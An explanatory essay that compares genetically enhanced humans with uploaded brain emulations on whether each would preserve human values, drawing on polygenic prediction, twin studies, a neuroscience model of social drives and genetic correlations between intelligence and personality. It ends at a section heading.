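# Value preservation in genetically enhanced humans compared with uploaded minds

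## What are the two routes, and what would count as keeping human values?

Genetic enhancement and whole-brain emulation are two proposed ways to create minds more capable than those of people alive today without designing them from scratch. Genetic enhancement means raising a future person's expected intelligence by choosing among embryos or editing DNA before birth. Emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's parts and their causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain does. An upload is the person-like mind produced by running an emulation of a human brain. Companies already sell a weak form of genetic enhancement, while emulation has so far covered only part of a fruit fly.

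Some people who worry about superhuman AI have proposed both genetic enhancement and uploading as responses to it. They argue that nobody yet knows how to give a machine far cleverer than its makers values that people could live with, and that humans of present ability may not work it out in time. More capable human thinkers might solve the problem first, or make the machine unnecessary. Such thinkers would also start from something human, which is part of the appeal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists among the motives for emulation the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. The extra ability would be reassuring only if human values were kept, and advocates and critics dispute whether enhanced humans would be safe by default. There is a similar doubt about uploads.

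### Genetic enhancement, from population data to a grown person

Test-makers scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a trait, is 15 points. About one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is at least two SDs above average.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. People often misread it as the share of the trait that genes produce. For example, genes build the hand, but the heritability of finger number is low because most adults who lack a finger lost it in an accident. Twin studies find a high heritability for IQ, but that figure also describes differences among people in a particular place and time, and it does not establish how any one child will turn out.

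Researchers look for the genetic differences that affect a trait by running a genome-wide association study. They collect DNA and test results from a large sample, sometimes millions of people, and check each site across the genome for a correlation with the trait, as Lee and Morris (2025) explain in a review of genetic research on intelligence. Each site has a tiny effect, and a polygenic score adds these effects into a prediction. According to Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, each copy of a height-raising variant is associated with an extra 0.1 to 1 millimetre, and a person can carry two copies. Suppose a score used only three variants, worth 0.5, 0.3 and 1 millimetre per copy. An embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies would score 1.3 millimetres, and a sibling with 0, 1 and 2 copies would score 2.3, so the sibling would rank higher. Real scores are calculated the same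 way but use many more variants.

A correlation across a population could reflect family circumstances rather than DNA. Comparing siblings is a way to check. Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so genetic differences between siblings are as random as the assignment of patients in a drug trial. Lee and Morris cite a study that used this randomness and found an effect on IQ about 80% as large as the uncorrected one, so most of the correlation is causal. They add that the DNA sites most strongly associated with IQ tend to act through the development of the nervous system. This is one reason to ask about genetic correlation, the extent to which the genetic influences on two traits overlap.

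Polygenic scores are still weak predictors. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that they account for at most 18% of the differences between people across cognitive and educational outcomes. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* separates the two, with a maximum of 18% for school achievement and 11% for cognitive abilities. The scores also depend on the population used to build them. Porneso imagines a score for educational achievement built from sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about education today.

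In practice a couple goes through IVF, a laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo, a company computes the scores, and the parents choose. The likely gain takes one line of arithmetic. Scores vary about half as much among siblings as in the population (in variance, the square of the SD), and the best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 SDs above the mean. With a score that explains 10% of the differences in IQ,

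gain ≈ 1.54 × √(0.10 × ½) × 15 ≈ 5 IQ points

over an embryo picked at random. Published estimates fall around that number. A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gets 6 points from ten embryos as an upper bound, and the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child* speaks of perhaps a few. The company Herasight offers 6 to 9, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. A larger figure comes from another company, Nucleus Genomics, whose model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026. If that is the distance from the lowest embryo to the highest, the gain over a random pick would be about half of it, some 7 points, and the companies disagree less than their advertising does.

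CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes Nucleus selling predictions of an embryo's intelligence in December 2026. A year earlier, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had stated that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening.

Editing could in principle go further than selection, because it does not depend on which variants the parents carry, but it is much less advanced. Gefen (2026) reports in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* that researchers at Columbia University have used base editing, which changes single DNA letters, on human embryos they never intended for pregnancy. Traits like intelligence would need many edits. On Porneso's figures for height, an extra five centimetres would take at least 25 changed variants if all were of the largest size, and 250 if all were of the smallest. Editors would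 also have to know which variants affect the trait. A clinic can rank embryos by a variant that is only near the causal one on the chromosome, but editing that variant would not change the trait. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function.

The ambitions that link genetic enhancement to AI go far beyond 5 points. Some advocates want people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level so rare that chance would be unlikely to produce even one such person among today's eight billion. No existing method comes close to producing such people.

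An enhanced person (someone born after genetic enhancement for intelligence) starts life as a baby and takes two decades to become a capable adult, however large the gain in intelligence. In *Charting the Cognitive Development of Children Using Adult "Polygenic g Scores"*, Lin and Plomin followed a sample from age 2 to age 25 and found that the correlation between polygenic score and IQ rose from .03 to .37. Either the difference has hardly developed at 2 or tests for toddlers cannot detect it. Either way, in early childhood an enhanced person would look much like other children to the people raising them.

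### Emulation, from a brain to a running model

Emulation ideally begins while the brain's owner is alive. In the sequence Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the cells respond. After death, technicians chemically fix the brain to preserve its structure, remove it and destroy it by cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image the sections. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its errors, to produce a complete map of which cells connect to which. Modellers write equations for the cells and for the synapses, the junctions between them, and adjust the numbers in those equations until the model's activity matches the recordings. Then they run the model with a simulated or robotic body and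 compare its behaviour with the original's.

Nearly all of this is out of reach for humans. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Images of an entire human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives. Recording the brain's activity may be even harder than imaging its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-neuron recording across a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer much of what the cells do from their structure and chemistry, and electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry. Current models also mostly leave out neuromodulators, brain chemicals such as dopamine and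 serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. It is unsettled how much of this detail a copy would need to keep someone's character, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the preservation of personality outside their scope.

Uploading research has so far reached the fruit fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons and some fifty million synapses driving a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) stresses that the model has no plasticity, the changes in connections through which a brain learns, so it cannot form a memory. A human upload with the same limitation might wake up loving its family, but it could never get to know a grandchild born after the scan.

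Emulation also requires more than imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was absent. Similarly, the diary model might express all the writer's loyalties without anything inside it that works as loyalty did in the writer. Even a true emulation can be a poor one, because emulations vary in fidelity, which is how closely they match the brain they were copied from.

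### What "values" covers

The term "human values" covers at least five different things. Innate drives are motivations that the brain develops without teaching, such as hunger, fear, attachment and concern for status. Temperament is a person's settled emotional style, including how easily they get frightened or lose patience and how much company they want. Empathy is the disposition to feel with other people and to be moved by it. It overlaps with temperament but is separate, since someone can be calm, sociable and indifferent to another's pain. Moral beliefs are claims that a person can state and defend, for instance that lying is wrong or that animals matter. Commitments to particular people are not applications of a general rule. A mother, for example, would not transfer her love for her son to a better-behaved boy.

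A newborn, enhanced or not, has drives and the beginnings of a temperament, but no moral beliefs. Those develop later, along with commitments to particular people. If the copying worked, an upload would have all five from the moment it first ran, and it could lose one while keeping the others. Beliefs are the easiest to check, because one can ask about them. They may also be the least informative, since a person can keep stating a principle after losing the concern that made them act on it.

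### Three standards of preservation

Under a standard of continuity, values survive if the same person holds them before and after the intervention. This standard fits an upload because friends can put the same questions to the original and to the copy. Living people's values change too, so a fair test would discount changes the original would have gone through anyway and look for value drift, a change in values that the person or population would not have endorsed beforehand. The standard does not fit an enhanced child, because an embryo has no values to compare with the child's later ones. Parents who choose one embryo over another affect which possible person is born, but they do not alter anybody's values.

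We can ask whether a newborn's values as an adult will fall within the normal human range, and psychologists could check this with the tests they already use. But the range is very wide. It includes torturers as well as nurses, and a group's average can shift while its members stay inside it. If every enhanced person were one standard deviation (SD) less empathetic than they would otherwise have been, the typical one would be less empathetic than 84% of people today, which is not unusual. But the share of people more than two SDs below today's average would rise from about 2% to 16%, and a society with seven times as many people with such low empathy might work quite differently.

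The remaining standard is endorsement, which requires that people alive today would approve of the resulting values. This excludes some cases that meet the other two standards. A perfect upload of a cruel man keeps his values and stays within the human range, but most people would still not want him copied. However, people alive today disagree about values, and their approval is a doubtful guide to what comes later. Many devout Europeans of 1600 would have seen religious toleration as a collapse of values, and requiring their endorsement would have ruled out much of what people now count as moral progress. A looser version of the standard requires approval only of how values change, for example through argument and experience rather than a copying fault.

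Suppose religious parents chose their daughter, Ruth, from ten embryos for her high score. At thirty she is healthy and kind, has old friends, and rings her parents every Sunday, but she no longer believes in their religion.

The continuity standard can't be used to judge Ruth at birth. Between fifteen and thirty, her loss of faith counts as value drift, because at fifteen she believed and would have been horrified at the thought of losing her faith. This result is awkward because the same is true of many ordinary teenagers, which suggests that drift is a reason to look closer, not proof of damage. She easily meets the normal-range standard, since people of every level of ability leave their parents' religion. Whether the change meets the endorsement standard depends on whom one asks. Her parents grieve, her secular neighbours approve, and some believers would defend her freedom to leave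 while regretting that she left.

Ruth still has her drives, temperament, empathy and love for her parents, but she no longer holds a set of beliefs that they taught her. She seems to have kept human values and dropped her family's tradition, though her parents may have cared most about the tradition. Her case alone cannot show that the enhancement played any part in the change. If nine in ten enhanced children left their parents' religion, but only three in ten of their unenhanced siblings did, the difference would need explaining.

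Suppose a team later scans the brain of Ruth's father and runs the upload. The upload accepts every article of the faith but feels nothing when Ruth calls. Some living fathers feel as little, so this is still within the normal range. If we judged by a questionnaire about doctrine, we would conclude that the father's values had survived and Ruth's had not. Most people who knew the family would say that Ruth had kept her values and that the upload had lost her father's.

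## Where do a person's values come from?

Ruth got her genes and her religion from her parents. By thirty she had dropped the religion but kept her affectionate temperament. If values mostly develop as the brain grows, enhanced children should end up with human values under almost any ordinary upbringing, but if every child has to learn them, much depends on who teaches them and whether the child accepts the teaching. An upload, by contrast, needs a copy of both what the original person was born with and what that person learned.

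### Would enhanced people be safe because they are human?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone. They want companies to stop developing frontier AI, and they think making people more intelligent is the most promising thing to try afterwards. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they argue that people with enhanced intelligence would pose no major "human alignment" problem because they would still have much the same kind of brain and the same emotions as people today. They write that the smartest people alive share the basic prosocial motives of everyone else, whereas an AI trained to sound human may be nothing like a human underneath.

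Yudkowsky and Soares set conditions for enhancing people's intelligence. The people should be visibly altruistic and charitable to begin with, their intelligence should rise only slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They call the enhancement modest, though they hope for people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann.

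The condition about altruism makes sense for an adult volunteer, but nobody can test an embryo for altruism. An institution could apply the test only about twenty years later, when it chose which enhanced adults to employ, and those it rejected would be just as intelligent as those it hired. "Slowly" also means something different for genetic enhancement. An adult's intelligence might increase in steps, with a pause after each to see what had changed. A genetically enhanced person gets the whole genetic difference at conception, so going slowly would mean making small gains over several generations.

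Critics of the plan agree that enhanced people would be human, but find this alarming because humans have innate drives for self-preservation, power, pleasure and status, which often set them against the common good. Clever sociopaths can hide their intentions, and power tends to corrupt people who seemed decent without it. On this view, the morals we most want to pass on are largely cultural, and they often oppose our innate drives. Societies developed them because cooperation benefited them, and people pass them on through language. An enhanced child would therefore not get these morals from their genes, and a language model could also learn them from human writing. The critics also point out that there are almost no data on people with extreme traits, and that nobody can pause a person or restore an earlier version.

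Some advocates of genetic enhancement expect much more value drift from brain emulation, because enhancement modifies a kind of brain that already works, while emulation has to get a mind running from nothing. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what a person wants, and their physiology is more varied than the cortex's, so modelling them accurately would take more research. Engineers would also copy what they could and fill the gaps by trial and error until the model worked. That process would settle details that a human childhood normally settles, and it could produce a model that works without having the right values.

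### Evidence from twins and adopted children

Identical twins share all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, researchers put the extra likeness down to genes. In its simplest form the calculation is

heritability ≈ 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

share due to a common home ≈ 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

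Whatever remains comes from experiences that the twins did not share, from chance in development, and from errors of measurement.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, applied a fuller version of this method to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. They used a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do, and rate how similar they are to each one. The answers fall along two main dimensions. The first contrasts concern for other people with the pursuit of one's own power and success. The second contrasts openness to change with conservation, which means a preference for order and conformity.

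On openness versus conservation, identical twins correlated at 0.40 and fraternal twins at about 0.20. The formulas give a heritability of 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.40 and an estimate of zero for the shared home. When Kandler and colleagues included the parents, they attributed 41% of the variation to genes, 59% to unshared experience and error, and again none to the shared home. For concern for others versus self-interest, genes accounted for 47%. The eight separate values in the questionnaire had lower heritabilities, averaging 26%, or 37% after a correction for unreliable answers. They ranged from zero for security to 47% for achievement, with benevolence at 40%.

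Estimates from other samples vary even more. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed every published twin study of values and found significant heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7%, with generally weaker effects of the shared family environment. This range is too wide to serve as an estimate, and it excludes nonsignificant results, such as the one for security in the German study. It is safer to conclude only that genes contribute something to most differences in values.

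The evidence on personality is more consistent. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, puts the heritability of personality traits at about 30 to 60% and reports that growing up in the same household typically does not make people more alike in personality. Adult attachment looks similar. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites heritabilities of 45% for anxious attachment and 39% for avoidant, with no effect of the shared home on either. But Schwaba and colleagues note that the common DNA variants researchers can measure account for only about 10% of the differences in personality. A clinic that wanted to select embryos for kindness as well as intelligence would therefore have little genetic information to guide it.

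Joseph (2013), a critic of twin research, points in *The Lost Study* to a 1998 adoption study that found no link in personality between birth parents and the 240 children they had given up for adoption. If genes explained 40% of the differences in personality and their effects added up, the parents' and children's personalities should have correlated at about 0.2. Twin studies may overstate heritability, perhaps because people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Alternatively, much of the genetic effect may come from particular combinations of genes. Identical twins share every combination, while a parent passes on only half of their genes and so breaks the combinations up. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, favours the second explanation for personality in *Heritability* (2025). Under either explanation, parents cannot count on passing on their temperament.

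Upbringing affects beliefs more than temperament, at least when the beliefs come with membership of a group. Byrnes cites research finding that upbringing strongly affected people's religious affiliation and political party, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. Someone raised Catholic or Muslim usually still identifies that way as an adult. Genes have more influence on where a person settles within the religion or party.

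Genetic influence on political attitudes also seems to appear only in adulthood. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, one study of people aged 9 to 75 found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before age 20 and clear signs afterwards. Among twins who grew up apart, the heritability of conservatism was 0.56. An enhanced fifteen-year-old's political views might therefore reveal more about the parents than about the child's future views. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) uses twin data to link changes in ideology over time to the environment, although genes help explain why people's views stay stable.

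### How alike are parents and children?

In the German families studied by Kandler and colleagues, parents' values only weakly predicted their children's. The correlation between one parent and one child on a given value ranged from about zero to 0.23. At a fairly typical correlation of 0.15, how much a mother cares about achievement accounts for about 2% of the differences among children in how much they care about it. Ruth's parents might therefore blame enhancement for a difference in values that is common without it.

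Even this slight resemblance was mostly genetic. On the simplest model, the 41% genetic share for openness versus conservation would by itself produce a parent-child correlation of about 0.2, slightly above the observed 0.07 to 0.16. For the eight separate values, Kandler and colleagues attribute only about 1% of the differences to what parents passed on non-genetically. The children were young and rated themselves, so I would not rely on the exact figure, but it would be normal for enhanced children's values to differ a good deal from their parents'.

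Parents do pass on some attitudes through upbringing. Kandler, Instinske and Bell, in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German families with twins whose average ages were 15, 21 or 27. Parents passed on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for convention and obedience to authority, partly by non-genetic routes. They passed on social dominance orientation, the belief that some groups should stand above others, almost entirely through their genes. Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, reports the researchers' suggestion that household rules deal with obedience and convention, whereas group hierarchy rarely comes up at home. Parents may have the most influence over values they have occasion to enforce every day.

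These figures describe differences between people, but the safety of enhanced people depends mostly on what nearly everyone has in common. On a scale from 1 to 6, the German children rated benevolence about 4.8 on average and power about 2.4. Their mothers gave averages of 4.6 and 2.4, and their fathers 4.5 and 3.0. A child who disagreed with both parents about adventure or tidiness would still very probably have rated kindness well above power. Twin correlations cannot explain this agreement. It might come from drives that all humans share, or from being taught in practically every German family, school and children's book. A lesson that everyone receives doesn't make people differ, so it adds nothing to the share of the differences that researchers attribute to upbringing.

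The content of a heritable attitude can also come from a person's environment. Shultziner (2013), in *Genes and Politics*, argues that identical twins are more alike in politics than fraternal twins because the same conditions affect them in more similar ways, while the environment determines what they believe. Identical twins with a strong taste for order might both become strict Catholics in one town, or strict Communists in another. A twin study would find high heritability in either town, and an enhanced child with the same genes could become either.

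Personality is also only weakly correlated with political attitudes. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that the largest correlations for the five broad traits psychologists usually measure are about 0.2 to 0.3, which means a single trait accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in an attitude. Agreeableness, the trait that includes compassion and trust, has no consistent relation to any political attitude. Even if parents could ensure that their child was compassionate, they would not know which political causes the child would support.

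### How innate drives could give rise to learned values

Twin studies don't settle how genes give rise to a brain that cares about other people. Byrnes proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts life almost empty and builds up everything a person knows. A steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that send the learning system signals about what is good or bad. In an earlier introduction to the theory, Byrnes compares a person with a squirrel. Both have a cortex that learns in a roughly similar way, but the human brainstem might reward gaining status while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so they learn to do very different things.

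The difficulty is that no gene can contain the concept of your sister or of an insult. Byrnes starts with an easier case, the fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector for small skittering things, which triggers alarm. Each time, part of the learning system records what the person was seeing and thinking, and learns to predict the alarm. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to trigger it. The detector and the alarm come from the genes, but the person learns from experience to associate the alarm with the word, with webs and with dark basement corners.

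Byrnes thinks compassion develops in a similar way. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and the way people walk, and set off a signal that amounts to "thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal turns our attention away from our own bodily sensations, and the brain treats whatever feeling the cortex produces in that moment as the other person's. We find their pleasure rewarding if we like them, and their pain rewarding if we hate them. He argues that the same circuit makes us want others to like and admire us, because it responds most strongly at moments when the other person is often thinking about us, such as just after they make eye contact.

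A culture could pass its norms to a child through this wish for approval. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines that Carol admires Doris, and so feels good doing whatever Doris values, whether that is being honest or wearing baggy jeans. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes the related argument that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment.

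Byrnes considers the division into two systems rock-solid, but he calls the particular social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best, and nobody has yet located the cells that would mark someone as friend or enemy. Researchers also disagree about how much of our moral psychology is innate. The prevailing theory is that people genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for handling rules, but Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. If Heyes is right, enhanced children would inherit less of their moral psychology than Byrnes supposes and would have to acquire more of it from other people.

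Still, some version of Byrnes's picture seems likely, and it requires both sides of the dispute to revise their views somewhat. The critics are right that people learn the content of their morals, but they overstate the conflict between innate drives and morality. Wanting a friend to be happy and wanting to deserve admiration are drives too. Exposure to a culture also doesn't guarantee that a person will adopt its morals. Byrnes suspects, with low confidence, that one kind of sociopath is born with unusually weak bodily arousal. Such people grow up with the same stories and scoldings as everyone else and can often recite the rules. If he is right, learning a morality from language is much easier than coming to care about it, and the same applies to language models.

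Yudkowsky and Soares also have reason to be less comfortable, because the drives that enhanced people would share with the rest of us include spite and a wish for approval from whoever they happen to admire. Suppose an enhanced girl finds most adults slow and admires only a few other enhanced teenagers. Entirely normal drives would lead her to adopt that group's norms, whatever they were.

### What each route passes on

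Genetic enhancement passes on the brain systems that produce values. The child's hypothalamus and brainstem develop normally, and with a method as weak as choosing among ten embryos, the child is one the parents could have had by chance. But the child has to learn every commitment and moral belief from other people, who may teach them badly. For emulation, a good scan of an adult's brain would capture decades of learning, including promises, grudges and the sound of a daughter's voice, so nobody would have to teach these to the copy. But the copy also needs a working hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many small and varied groups of cells whose chemistry current imaging methods mostly miss.

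Damage to the steering system might not show at first. Suppose that the upload of Ruth's father wakes up with its learned connections intact but with a fault in the circuit that makes other people's happiness rewarding. When Ruth calls, the connections built up over thirty years predict warmth, and the upload feels some. If Byrnes is right, these predictions need confirmation from the steering system, which the faulty circuit would not provide. The warmth would fade over weeks or months of further learning, until the upload knew that it was supposed to love its daughter but no longer felt it. An upload that could not learn would avoid this decline, but it would also be unable to learn anything new.

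I think damage to a person's drives is more serious than the loss of particular values, because working drives can support new values. A person who abandons one faith or party may find another, or do without, and usually goes on caring about other people. If the drives are faulty, more teaching may only make the person better at reciting values. Working drives are not enough without an upbringing, though. Byrnes accepts that children who grow up without human care show obvious lifelong effects, and he warns that twin and adoption studies cannot predict the results of a kind of childhood that none of their subjects had. Growing up among people much less intelligent than oneself, or among a handful of equals, might be such a childhood.

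This advantage of genetic enhancement also depends on leaving the brain circuits behind fear, attachment and compassion unchanged. Those circuits form in the developing nervous system, where variants linked to IQ also tend to act.

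## Which traits share genes with intelligence?

Some of the DNA variants linked to intelligence also affect other traits, an effect geneticists call pleiotropy. Vocabulary, for instance, seems to share a few variants with bone density. Parents who choose an embryo for intelligence are therefore also slightly selecting for other traits. How much this matters for values depends on whether the variants that raise intelligence mostly push those other traits in the same direction. In one comparison, 38 of the 136 places in the genome linked to neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, were also among 205 linked to general intelligence. But some variants that raise intelligence raise neuroticism and others lower it, so much of their effect on neuroticism cancels out.

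A genetic correlation measures what remains after this cancelling, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1, the genetic influences on two traits would rise and fall exactly together, and at 0, someone's genetic tendency towards one trait would not help predict their genetic tendency towards the other. The traits themselves may correlate differently, because upbringing and luck also affect them.

This average over the genome is the right figure for embryo selection, because a polygenic score adds up variants from across the genome. It is less useful for editing. Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues (2024), in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, point out that a genome-wide figure can hide opposite correlations in different regions. Someone who edited fifty chosen variants might get side effects that were larger or smaller than the average suggests,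 or in the opposite direction.

### How researchers estimate a genetic correlation

Researchers can check whether two traits share genes without measuring both in the same people. One team can compare patients with schizophrenia to healthy people, another can use puzzles to measure intelligence in volunteers from a different country, and a third can compare the two sets of results variant by variant. The usual method is LD score regression, which requires only the published summary of each genome-wide study.

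Neighbouring variants tend to travel together from parent to child, so the signal at one site partly reflects the sites around it. The "LD" in the name stands for linkage disequilibrium, the technical term for this. A site's LD score is high if it has many neighbours that travel with it, and such a site picks up more of the real effects nearby. For each site, researchers take its association with each trait, divided by the uncertainty in that association, and multiply the two results together. If the traits share genetic influences that point the same way, the products will tend to be positive, and larger at sites with high LD scores. If the influences point opposite ways, the products become more negative as the LD score rises. In symbols, for site *j*,

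expected product at *j* = (√(N₁N₂) × ρ / M) × ℓⱼ + constant

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people in the two studies, M is the number of variants, ℓⱼ is the LD score and ρ is the genetic covariance, the quantity the researchers want. Some problems, such as having the same people in both studies, add about the same amount at every site whatever its LD score. They end up in the constant and leave the slope alone. The last step puts the covariance on a scale from −1 to +1:

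genetic correlation = ρ / √(h₁² × h₂²)

Here h₁² and h₂² are the shares of the variation in each trait that are associated with the measured variants. Suppose these are 20% for intelligence and 8% for a tendency to feel distressed, and that the covariance is −0.024. The genetic correlation is then −0.024 / √(0.20 × 0.08), or about −0.19. The two traits would therefore share less than 4% of their genetic variation (0.19 squared), so an embryo's intelligence score would be a very weak predictor of how easily the child would get upset.

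### Variants that act on one trait through another

A genetic correlation can arise in two ways. A variant might alter something basic in the brain, such as how readily synapses change, and thereby affect both reasoning and mood. Or it might directly affect only reasoning, and better reasoning might then improve mood. In the second case, Ruth, who was chosen as an embryo for her high score, might be calmer than her siblings would have been because she found school easy and got a job she liked.

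If a genetic variant affects mood separately from intelligence, a clinic could in principle avoid it and choose others that raise intelligence without the side effect. If the variant affects mood through its effect on intelligence, any method of raising intelligence would also affect mood. That effect would depend on circumstances, however, and could reverse in a world that made life miserable for clever children.

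Researchers try to tell the two apart with Mendelian randomisation. They take the variants most strongly linked to intelligence and check whether those with larger effects on intelligence also have proportionally larger effects on mood, as they should if intelligence affects mood. Slaney, Mac Giollabhui and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture*, did this with data on 57,946 Dutch adults who had rated how often they felt emotions such as nervousness or excitement over the past four weeks. They added up the ratings for unpleasant emotions to measure negative affect and those for pleasant emotions to measure positive affect. The analysis suggested that each additional SD of intelligence lowers negative affect by about 0.11 SD, or 0.07 SD when the team dropped variants more strongly tied to mood than to intelligence.

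Slaney and colleagues also found signs of effects in the other direction, with depression lowering intelligence and wellbeing raising it. The effects could run both ways. But the same pattern would appear if many of the variants acted on something that underlies both traits, and they accept that their methods would give misleading answers if most of the variants did so. I would treat the direction of cause as open.

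### The estimates

*Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (de la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob, 2025) provides the best single set of figures for intelligence. It combines genetic results for seven tests in UK Biobank, a large British health study, into one measure of general intelligence. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679. The figures for affect come from Slaney and colleagues, who used a separate study of general cognitive ability in 373,617 people. An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be chance, though de la Fuente and colleagues applied a stricter threshold because they tested twenty traits.

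| Trait | Genetic correlation with intelligence | Standard error | People in the study of the trait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affect | −0.19 | 0.04 | 57,946 | Slaney and colleagues |
| Positive affect | −0.06 | 0.04 | 57,946 | Slaney and colleagues |
| Loneliness | −0.15 | 0.03 | 452,302 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Openness to experience | 0.02 | 0.04 | 220,015 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
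| Conscientiousness | −0.12 | 0.04 | 234,880 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Schizophrenia | −0.39 | 0.03 | 117,494 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.25 | 0.03 | 101,963 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| ADHD | −0.28 | 0.03 | 103,135 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Autism | 0.08 | 0.04 | 43,778 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Years of schooling | 0.44 | 0.02 | 3,037,499 | de la Fuente and colleagues |

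For the four psychiatric conditions, the number of people is an effective sample size. This is how many people a study with equal numbers of patients and healthy people would need to be as informative as the real one.

Most of these correlations are weak, and parents would welcome most of the clear ones. Variants that raise intelligence tend to go with less distress, less loneliness and a lower risk of schizophrenia. *GWAS meta-analysis reveals novel loci and genetic correlates for general cognitive function* had already reported the link with schizophrenia in 2017, from a sample of about 35,000 people. The correlation with positive affect is indistinguishable from zero, so the same variants seem to reduce unpleasant feelings without adding pleasant ones.

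### Personality

The five broad personality traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), published in *Nature* in September, is by far the largest genetic study of them. It pooled 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people per trait, and found 1,260 separate variants associated with the traits. Together, common variants explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the differences between people, depending on the trait.

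Despite its size, the study does not settle how personality relates to intelligence. Its 2025 preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, by Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, gives genetic correlations between the five personality traits and 67 other characteristics. These include schooling, income, diet and hours of sleep, but not performance on intelligence tests.

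The table's figures for openness and conscientiousness come from the smaller data set of Gupta and colleagues. Most participants were American veterans, who were about 65 years old on average and only 8% women. They answered two questions about each trait. Estimates for neuroticism from other large samples are around −0.16, close to the figure for negative affect. There is no comparably solid estimate for extraversion or agreeableness. Gupta and colleagues found essentially no genetic overlap between either trait and years of schooling, which is mildly reassuring, but schooling is a poor substitute for intelligence.

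The gap is worst for agreeableness, the trait of the five closest to what people mean by good values. Common variants explain less of it than of any other trait in the *Nature* study. The genetic influences on it also differ more between groups of people. In their review, Schwaba and colleagues report an average genetic correlation between groups of 0.72 for agreeableness, compared with 0.90 for the other four traits. They suggest that cultures may differ in what they count as disagreeable. If the British took sarcasm as friendliness and Americans took it as rudeness, variants that made people sarcastic would raise agreeableness in Britain and lower it in the United States.

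Even if intelligence variants lower neuroticism, it does not follow that they raise agreeableness. The genetic correlation between intelligence and neuroticism is −0.16, and Gupta and colleagues found one of −0.51 between neuroticism and agreeableness. These correlations are too weak to determine even the sign of the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness, which could mathematically be anything from about −0.77 to +0.93.

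The negative correlation for conscientiousness may partly reflect how people rate themselves. A clever person surrounded by high achievers might feel lazy while working as hard as anyone. In Estonia, where friends and relatives also rated the participants, Schwaba and colleagues found a genetic correlation of only 0.68 between self-ratings and others' ratings of conscientiousness, the lowest of the five traits. An enhanced child might therefore be slightly less diligent than they would otherwise have been, or might just be slightly more self-critical.

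### Reasoning and knowledge can have opposite correlations

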